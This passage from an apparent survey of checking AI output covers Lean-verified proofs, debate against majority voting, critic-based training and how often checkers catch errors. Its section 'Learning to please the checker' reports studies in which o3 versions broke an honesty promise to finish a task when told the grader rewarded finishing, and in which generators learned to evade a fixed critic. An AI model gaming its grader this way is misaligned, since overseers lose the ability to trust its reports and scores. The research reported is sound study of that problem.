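The code can also be right while the accompanying paper describes something else. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper together with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. But Lean checked only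 the proof in the code, so readers can't assume that every argument in the paper has been verified.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Its earlier, much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included Lean code for every result.

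OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae reports that outside experts detected the error.

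The three withdrawn manuscripts almost certainly had no complete Lean proof of their main results, although this is inferred from the withdrawals, and OpenAI is not reported to have confirmed it. If Lean had accepted proofs of faithful statements of those results, the results would still be proved, and OpenAI would only have had to correct the prose. The manuscripts may have had code for some of their steps, or code that proved something other than the stated results. If the code proved something else, that mismatch would explain the withdrawals more naturally than a sign error.

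So the episode, if anything, supports classing the manuscripts without code as unresolved. It isn't evidence against formal checking. Three withdrawals in a day are also a poor guide to how many errors remain, because experts had hardly begun to read the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

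Coverage also varied widely between fields. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. In theoretical computer science, Chen and colleagues count 121 problems, all but 22 of which had complete Lean proofs. Turing Agent has since completed three of those 22, one of which needed about a hundred intermediate results. An unresolved proof can therefore become a verified one without a person reading it through, provided that somebody checks the statement.

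### Proofs about tables of data

Lean can also check reasoning about the world, but someone must first put the claim and the evidence into formal language. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents EG-VAR, a system that does this for questions about tables.

Suppose a language model is asked which state in a table has the highest rate of HIV infection. Ordinary software reads the table and records the contents of cells, such as "Alabama". Rules written in advance for that table specify what its contents mean, such as that one column names states and another gives their infection rates. The model then proposes an answer and a proof, and Lean's kernel checks that the answer follows from the recorded cells and the rules. If the proof passes, the system labels the answer "verified", and otherwise it abstains. The model can choose which cells to look up but can't make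 up their contents, because only the software that reads the table can add evidence to the proof.

On 120 numerical questions that already had a correct formal version, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools but no proof got 114 right, and with only the table it got 107. Ren then changed values in the tables to test whether the models would use the table's values or memorized ones. EG-VAR always used the table's values. Claude Sonnet did so 80% to 90% of the time with tools, and 50% to 80% without them.

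That second test also shows that "verified" here means only that an answer follows from the table. If someone has altered the table, EG-VAR will still supply a valid proof of an answer that follows from it, even though that answer may be false.

In practice nobody prepares a formal version of each question in advance, so Ren also had the models write it themselves. Claude Sonnet got the meaning wrong for four of the 120 questions (3.3%) and Claude Opus for two (1.7%). A further 4.2% of the questions were ambiguous. The comparison is rough, but the model with tools and no proof made only six mistakes in the earlier test, so translation errors may remove most of the advantage of formal proof. A mistranslated question can also come back labelled "verified", with a valid proof that answers a different question. Ren's guarantees explicitly exclude this case, along with errors in the rules about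 what a table means.

These error rates are far lower than Turing Agent's error rate of roughly 40% in stating theorems, probably because a question about a table needs only a small vocabulary that someone has already defined. Ren hopes that publishers will eventually attach formal descriptions to their data, which would spread the work of defining such vocabularies.

Even then, formal proof alone could not verify many claims about policy. "The programme reduced unemployment" has no single formal version. Someone has to choose the period, the region and an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, and people who disagree about the programme often disagree about those choices. Lean could check the reasoning only after they had settled them.

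## The case for putting the effort into the model instead

A critic, a search step and a proof checker all use computation that a developer could instead use for a larger generator, more training or several attempts at each question. People who favor improving the model regard many extra stages as an inefficient substitute for a better one. They want anyone who adds a stage to show that it works better than running the generator more often.

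Few of the systems described so far have passed that test, though Aletheia came close. Researchers have most often applied it to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Each copy acts as both generator and critic, so the results are also evidence about critics, but they aren't conclusive for critics with their own instructions or tools.

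### Voting over repeated answers

The usual alternative to debate is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and software picks the most common final answer. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 21 attempts is right 83% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over five attempts lowers that to 32%.

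When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a vote over enough samples is almost always correct as long as the right answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well below half. But in their bound, halving its lead over the next most likely answer quadruples the number of samples needed.

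Voting picks the most common answer, so software must be able to tell when two answers match. It works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for long reports.

### Debate and the vote it starts from

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks and then debate for two, three or five rounds. They tried three arrangements for which copies read which answers, and compared the results with a vote on the copies' first answers. The table gives average accuracy.

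| | One answer | Best debate setting | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did worse than voting despite using more computation, since voting needs only the answers that the debate starts with. For Qwen, however, the whole gap comes from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting got 99% right and debate got 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

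Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each copy gives the right answer a probability of 60%. On average, 60% of the messages it reads will also be right. If every message shifts its belief by the same amount, some debates will raise the probability and others will lower it, but the average will stay at 60%, which makes the probability a martingale. The proof assumes that a copy counts its peers' answers without weighing their reasons, which are what debate is supposed to add. But the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so the assumption may not be far off for models this small.

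The researchers then steered the debate towards the majority, for instance by having each copy adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. This raised Qwen's best average to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

### Comparisons at equal computation

Earlier studies often made debate look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat simply asking the model for an answer in 34 of 45 comparisons. But no debate method was significantly better than a single answer with step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, even though each debate method called the model about six times.

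Prompts explain some of that result, because two of the debate methods didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning and improved when the researchers added that instruction. In one exception, a method called AgentVerse scored 85.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 78.0% for the single answer. AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the models the results, so its lead may well come from this outside evidence.

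Studies from 2026 match the budgets more closely. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine samples. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks but had no advantage over the vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread one another's answers. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate's margin over voting ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points across six token budgets, and none of the differences was clearly more than chance.

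The budget can also go towards one longer answer, but the evidence for that is less consistent. In *Think More or Read More?*, debate beat one long chain of reasoning by up to 9.9 points, and voting gave the same advantage. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the open model Ministral got 70.0% of a set of hard knowledge questions right with one longer answer of about 1,500 tokens, and 62.0% with debate, which used about 28,600. On hard arithmetic problems, though, Qwen got 43.5% with a longer answer and 58.8% with debate. These small models stopped writing long before they reached the limit, so the results may not hold for models trained to reason at length. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents did better by an average of only 0.7 points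 over 96 comparisons.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies that compared multi-agent systems with baselines using repeated sampling or a matched budget. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and were no better in 74% of 474 comparisons. Where the studies explicitly matched a resource, the gap was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies set out to test debate sceptically, so the averages can't show how often debate fails in general.

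Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Five copies debating for three rounds got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 samples got 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A pipeline that treats agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore measure it before the copies see one another's answers.

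The balance between repaired and spoiled answers works much as it does in self-correction. If each round repairs a share *r* of wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of right ones, and these rates stay constant, each agent's accuracy moves towards

*r* / (*r* + *h*).

With *r* at 30% and *h* at 10%, the break-even accuracy is 75%, so debate would improve a model that starts at 60% and make one that starts at 90% worse.

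### Results that favour debate or mixed models

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got a more favourable result with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They estimated each method's running time and compared accuracy on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy was 64.3% with a single answer, 68.7% with voting and 70.0% with debate. Mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model write drafts and later copies combine them, did best at 71.4%.

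Each of these scores is based on 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of nearly three points, although the comparison between methods is somewhat more precise because they all answered the same questions. The researchers also used the same questions to choose each method's best setting and to report its score, which favours methods with more settings to vary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting with the 8B version of the model. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Wunderlich and colleagues also tested the 8B version and report that multi-agent methods, at their best settings, were more efficient at both sizes.

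Other findings by Wunderlich and colleagues support investing in the model. Larger models answering once could be more efficient than smaller ones answering many times. Extra computation helped mainly where the model was weak. Using 15 to 20 times as much raised accuracy on hard questions from 8.4% to 17.4%, but on easy ones only from 94.4% to 96.6%. A developer could therefore save most of the computation by reserving extra attempts for hard questions, if software can identify them in advance.

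Debate is more promising when it mixes different models, because they may make different errors. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. Zhang and colleagues sent each call in a debate at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Their best mixed system averaged 76.7% across nine benchmarks, which they compared with 72.5%, the average of the two models answering alone. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks when it answered once, step by step, so a developer with access to both models would have done as well by using only GPT-4o-mini.

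Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. Their debates used three inexpensive models from different companies, and a small trained model chose which earlier answers each model would read. The researchers let the voting methods draw extra samples to make up for the computation the debates used for communication.

| | Best vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with trained selection |
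|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 64.0% | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 63.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

Ye and colleagues write that this settles whether debate is valuable. That seems premature, since each test set has only 100 problems and the lead on MMLU-Pro is less than one question. The best voting method on MMLU-Pro also used about a fifth less computation. But the science result is encouraging, and most of it comes from ordinary debate between the mixed models.

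Debate should also have an advantage when each agent holds different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents receive the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer, though they may still help a model use what it has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate with the evidence for each question split among five agents. Debate got 18.2% of the questions right, and a vote with nearly the same budget got 1.0%. Random guessing would have got 25%, and a single copy of the model that read all the evidence got 92.5%. When the evidence fits into a single prompt, putting it there works far better than having agents share it through debate.

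Some developers now train one model to carry out the whole debate. *Mixture of Debaters* (2026) adds 12 million parameters that let a single model switch between debating roles, and reports that this gives better results than separate debaters and uses 87% fewer tokens. More commonly, developers keep a checker during training and reward the generator for answers that pass.

### Training against a critic

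Pipelines that add a critic only after training have to catch the same kinds of error in every new answer. Using the critic during training can make the generator less likely to produce those errors, and readers don't have to wait while the critic checks each answer. The simplest method is to check every claim in every practice answer, but this requires many checks because long answers contain dozens of claims and training uses thousands of answers.

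*RLAC* (2025) needs fewer checks because a critic picks out only the likeliest fault. An answer is free of errors exactly when its worst claim is right, so one check is enough if the critic can find that claim. In an experiment on short biographies, the critic named a suspect fact and an outside validator looked it up in Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic earned the reward, and otherwise the generator did. Both models then learned from the result. Formally, the training looks for

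max over generators, min over critics, of the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*),

where *s* is the request, *a* is the answer, *c* is the fault that the critic names, and *R* is 1 if the answer survives the check and 0 if it doesn't.

The table shows the average number of facts per eight-sentence biography after training an open model, Qwen3-8B, in different ways.

| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right | Checks used |
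|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Fixed model that scores whole answers | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC removed three quarters of the wrong facts without reducing the number of right ones. It scored two points higher than checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks, but the test covered only 50 people, so that lead may be due to chance. On programming tasks, where the validator ran test cases, RLAC raised one model's average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran every test reached 55.9 and needed about 40 times as many test runs.

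### Grading the verifier's complaints

Wikipedia can't settle whether a proof is valid, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to judge proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and earned

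1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the first verifier's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the first verifier's criticisms, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. These ratings are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

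The verifiers were then used to train the generator. Without such training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same reply tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof with an accurate description of its faults receives 0.24, but the same proof presented as correct receives 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

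The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed the proofs. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed every check. One model can evidently learn both to generate proofs and to verify them, but this one still relied on a lengthy checking loop.

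### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model could also avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer, if its training rewarded that. Kalai and colleagues argue that current scoring rewards guessing instead. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. Ordinary marking gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the second. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing useful.

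The penalty for wrong answers that they propose, described earlier for a 90% threshold, is *t*/(1 − *t*) points for any stated confidence target *t*. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect

*c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guesser falls to 52 points while the honest model keeps its 70.

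Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated openly so that a model can adjust to it, which allows a single model to be best at every target. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best under some penalties and one that guesses more scores best under others. They also want the change made to the main benchmarks, because they argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing.

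Their argument is about incentives, and they didn't train a model under the new scoring. DeepSeekMath-V2 provides some later evidence, because its training rewards the generator for admitting a failure. Shao and colleagues report that when the model couldn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. This may not carry over to recalling birthdays, since a model can check its proof for faults but has nothing to check a half-remembered date against.

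Rewarding a model for avoiding errors can also make it leave out correct facts it could have given. In one RLAC experiment, the researchers froze the critic while the generator kept learning. The share of facts that were correct in biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 61.9% to 82.5%, but the number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8. When the critic kept learning too, the share was similar, at 81.7%, and the number of correct facts rose to 21.6. Anyone testing trained abstention therefore needs to count the correct answers a model withholds as well as the errors it avoids.

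### Learning to please the checker

The main objection to all this training is that a generator learns whatever earns the reward, and correct answers are only one way to earn it. If the checker misses some kind of error, training does not discourage that error and may even reinforce it.

In RLAC's programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training. A generator that wrote fewer bugs would lower that share by itself, but a critic that kept learning stayed above 39% even though its generator ended up better, at 93.3% on HumanEval compared with 92.1%. Some of the frozen critic's decline therefore seems to come from the generator learning to avoid the bugs that critic usually tested for. Training against a fixed scoring model was worse still, lowering the same generator's HumanEval score from 91.5% to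 89.0%.

There is also evidence that training can make a model more inclined to do whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

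A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming evaluations, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones. In a separate experiment, an open model deliberately trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model.

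These experiments concern promises and programming style, so they don't show how often a model would make up a fact to satisfy a checker. But they do show a problem with using the checker's scores to measure success. A model that aims to be right and one that aims to pass behave identically wherever the checker is correct. They differ only on the errors the checker misses, and its scores don't include those.

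### Retraining and grounding the checker

One reply from researchers who train models this way is to keep training the checker, as RLAC does, so that the generator can't settle into patterns that a fixed checker overlooks. Shao and colleagues likewise retrained their verifier on proofs from the improved generator. The verifier wrote several reviews of each new proof, and the second verifier voted on whether the complaints were valid. If enough of the harshest reviews held up, the proof received the low score those reviews gave. If no review contained a valid complaint, it received full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

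Both verifiers may miss the same subtle error. The flawed proof then receives full marks, and the next verifier trains on that incorrect label.

The other reply is to ground the checker in something outside the models, such as Wikipedia or the result of running a program. When the RLAC researchers replaced their validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below the untrained model's, so the gains depend on real evidence. But a validator can check only the claims its source covers. The same tool supplied the rewards for biographies and measured the final accuracy, so some of the measured gain could reflect errors the tool misses. The olympiad and Putnam results are more convincing in this respect because mathematicians judged the final proofs.

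A developer can get similar protection by keeping one checker out of training and using it only on finished answers. The generator then cannot learn that checker's particular weaknesses, although the checker may share weaknesses with those used in training.

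## How many errors do critics catch, and at what cost in false alarms?

A separate critic is worth having only if it catches many errors and rejects few correct answers. People who would rather rely on evidence, rules or training doubt that a model can do both. Researchers have measured how often critics catch errors and how often they reject correct answers in school mathematics, moral reasoning, citations and research-level proofs. Both rates vary widely, depending mostly on how hard the question is, how good the generator is and what kind of error the critic has to find.

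### Hard questions and strong generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks, 64 times each. The questions covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning, and all had known answers. Each model then acted as a verifier, checking a sample of answers from all 15 models without seeing the known answers. Where possible, half the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right.

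The false-rejection rate rose on harder questions, but the detection rate showed no clear trend. Verifiers seem to reject more right answers on hard questions because they tend to solve the question themselves and compare results, and their own solution is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's written reasoning. That model found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard questions, which leaves more than half of them unexplained by such mistakes.

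Comparing solutions can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two choose between the same two wrong options and agree half the time, so the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers. Its detection rate is 50% and its false-rejection rate is 100%, while a coin toss would give 50% for both. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers did worse than chance on some of the hardest logic questions.

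The generator's strength mainly affected the detection rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, so a difference in the questions can't explain the gap.

Weak generators contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving an answer. Strong generators more often make an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Across 98,782 wrong answers, self-contradictions and similar surface errors became rarer as generators improved.

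The earlier example of a better draft therefore looks optimistic, because it kept the detection rate at 80%. If the 20 remaining errors are also subtler and the detection rate falls to 40%, the checker catches eight of them and still raises 98 false alarms, so its flag precision is about 8%.

Checking helps weak generators more than strong ones. On mathematics questions of moderate difficulty, Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. A developer might save money by pairing a cheap generator with a good verifier, although the verifier also costs money to run.

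### When a stronger verifier adds little

Across all questions, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by averaging the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, this score rose almost linearly with the verifier's ability to solve them.

Verification performance levelled off on hard questions. In one group of hard mathematics questions, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to be able to solve such questions fairly reliably before getting better at solving them improves its verdicts.

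Solving ability also failed to predict verification ability on the easiest questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of them, but their verifier scores differed by about 10 points. A model that knows the right answer can evidently still miss flaws in an argument for a wrong one.

Replacing GPT-4o with the small Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier made little difference on very easy questions, on very hard ones, or with a strong generator. This is mainly because neither verifier helped much in those conditions, where filtering with either one raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

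Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and don't reason at length. The researchers also tried two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. Unlike the other verifiers, the Qwen3 models detected more errors as questions got easier, but they still had more trouble detecting errors from strong generators than from weaker ones.

### Missing premises and the cost of looking for them

An overall detection rate hides large differences between kinds of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of error in written explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They started with explanations that annotators had confirmed were sound, then removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

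In one study, 800 people each read one explanation and judged whether its reasoning contained an error. They caught 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the invented details and 39% of the missing steps, and wrongly reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Six models showed the same pattern, catching 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 30% to 68% of missing steps, depending on the model.

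A checker can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text. To notice a missing step, the checker has to work out what the argument needed and then see that the text leaves it out.

Having a model repeat a check helps less than one might expect because it tends to miss the same errors each time. When Park and colleagues had a model check the same explanations five times, it caught every contradiction on every attempt, but it caught missing steps in 28.4% of its attempts. If each missing step had the same independent chance of being noticed, five attempts would catch 81% of them at least once. The five attempts caught 42%, and the model missed the other 58% every time with that prompt.

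Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. The first prompt in the table asked only whether there was a factual or logical error. The second defined the three kinds of error, and the third also told the model to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Missing steps caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Sound explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
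| With definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Adding definitions did not increase false rejections, so the model could already recognise most of these omissions, but the prompt had to specify that they counted as errors. The third prompt caught a few more by making the model much more likely to reject explanations. Suppose 100 explanations in 1,000 lack a necessary premise and the other 900 are sound. The second prompt would catch 79 of the 100 and raise 180 false alarms. The third would catch 90 and raise 450, which is about 25 more false alarms for each additional omission caught.

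A checker told to look for a missing premise will nearly always find one, because every readable argument leaves something unsaid. Deciding whether the omission matters is harder. Some of the steps the researchers removed may also have been too obvious to need stating, in which case not flagging them was reasonable.

The benefit of the second prompt may not carry over to other pipelines, because the prompt described exactly the errors the researchers had planted. Park and colleagues point out that operators can write such a prompt only for kinds of error they already suspect. Missing steps are at least a good candidate for such a prompt, because they were also the most common fault in explanations that the six models wrote themselves.

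Verifiers also differ in how readily they reject answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier that detected 66% of wrong answers on a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16% of right ones. In another test, the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM detected 98% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. If one answer in ten were wrong, 31% of the answers rejected by the first verifier would be wrong, compared with 22% for the second. Researchers created the errors in the AceMath test by corrupting answers, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

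### Fake references

The HALLMARK benchmark, described earlier, covers 14 kinds of faulty reference, from invented identifiers to real papers with the wrong authors. Kim and colleagues tested 12 models that judged each reference from memory and some systems that could search databases. The table shows selected results.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier | 22% | 4% |
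| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 97% | 48% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 matches the two Claude models on detection rate, but it also rejects most genuine references. If 2% of references were faulty, only about one in nine flags would be correct even for Opus 4.7.

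Completely invented references were among the easier fakes to catch. Models had more trouble with a real paper listed under the wrong authors, or with a title that differed from the real one by a word or two. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the references with swapped authors and 58% of those with slightly altered titles. For swapped authors, catch rates ranged from 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 94% for Opus 4.7. Every name in such a reference may belong to a real researcher in the right field, so the checker has to know who wrote that particular paper.

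Kim and colleagues also compared fake references by how they were made. Software made most of them by editing one field of a genuine reference. GPT-5.1 wrote others from scratch, and some came from published papers.

| Source of the fake | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software edits | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Written by GPT-5.1 | 66% | 73% | 72% |
| Found in published papers | 89% | 98% | 94% |

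All three models had the most trouble with the model-written fakes, probably because these lack the small inconsistencies that editing a single field leaves behind. In an audit, 23 of the 113 supposed model-written fakes in this part of the benchmark turned out to describe real papers, and the researchers relabelled them before computing the table.

The high detection rates for references found in published papers may not hold for language-model errors in general, even though models presumably wrote many of these references. Auditors had already caught every one of them, so the sample leaves out any that were good enough to escape. They also tended to be cruder than the software edits. In the released data, 79% had more than one faulty field, compared with 13% of the edits.

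A separate set of citations that ChatGPT wrote for literature reviews is a better test of how the generator affects the share of errors caught. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty references written by the older GPT-3.5 and 58% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer papers, and more of its errors were wrong authors on real papers. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results on reasoning and suggests that stronger generators are harder to check because they stop making the easy kinds of error first.

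### When evidence adds false alarms

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 detected 97% of fake references, up from 84%, but it also rejected 48% of genuine ones, up from 41%. With the researchers' own lookup tool, Sonnet 4.6 detected 99% of the fakes but rejected 43% of genuine references, about three times as many as it did from memory. The models tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database covers only part of the literature.

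Kim and colleagues then applied two fixed rules to the results from three databases. The first rule rejected a reference if any database had no match, and its false-rejection rate was 73%. The second rejected a reference only if all three had no match, which lowered the rate to 5%. Both rules used the same search results, so how much a pipeline gains from retrieval depends heavily on how it treats a search that finds nothing.

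The best results came from running the lookup tool first and passing only the unresolved references to a model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this system detected 99% of the fake references and rejected 3.7% of the genuine ones. The researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound on performance.

Unfamiliar papers cause false alarms too. On references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-rejection rate rose to 76%, and seven other models also rejected most of the genuine papers. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, rejected only 7% and 12%. They may be better at allowing for gaps in their training data, or that data may include more of the papers.

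A checker's rates can also change without the developer doing anything. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false-rejection rate on the main test rose from 7% to 15% under the same model name. Rewording the prompt shifted a model's false-rejection rate by 10 to 37 points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. A rate measured once, with one prompt, is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many flags human reviewers will receive.

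### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how a verifier did on questions that nobody had settled, which benchmarks with known answers can't show. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a system that writes proofs and checks them itself, on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier passed answers to 212 of them.

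Mathematicians marked 12 of these answers as ambiguous, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a reading of the problem that missed its point and often made it trivial.

On the PhD-level exercises described earlier, more than 82% of the answers Aletheia returned were right. That share fell to 31.5% on open problems, which could have happened without its verifier becoming much worse. Most open problems are ones that people have tried and failed to solve, or whose published solutions they have failed to find, so very few of a system's answers to them will be right. Suppose 63 of 700 answers, or 9%, are right, and the verifier catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example. It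 passes about 57 right answers and 127 wrong ones, so 69% of the answers it passes are wrong. If 60% of the 700 answers were right instead, 87% of the answers it passed would be right.

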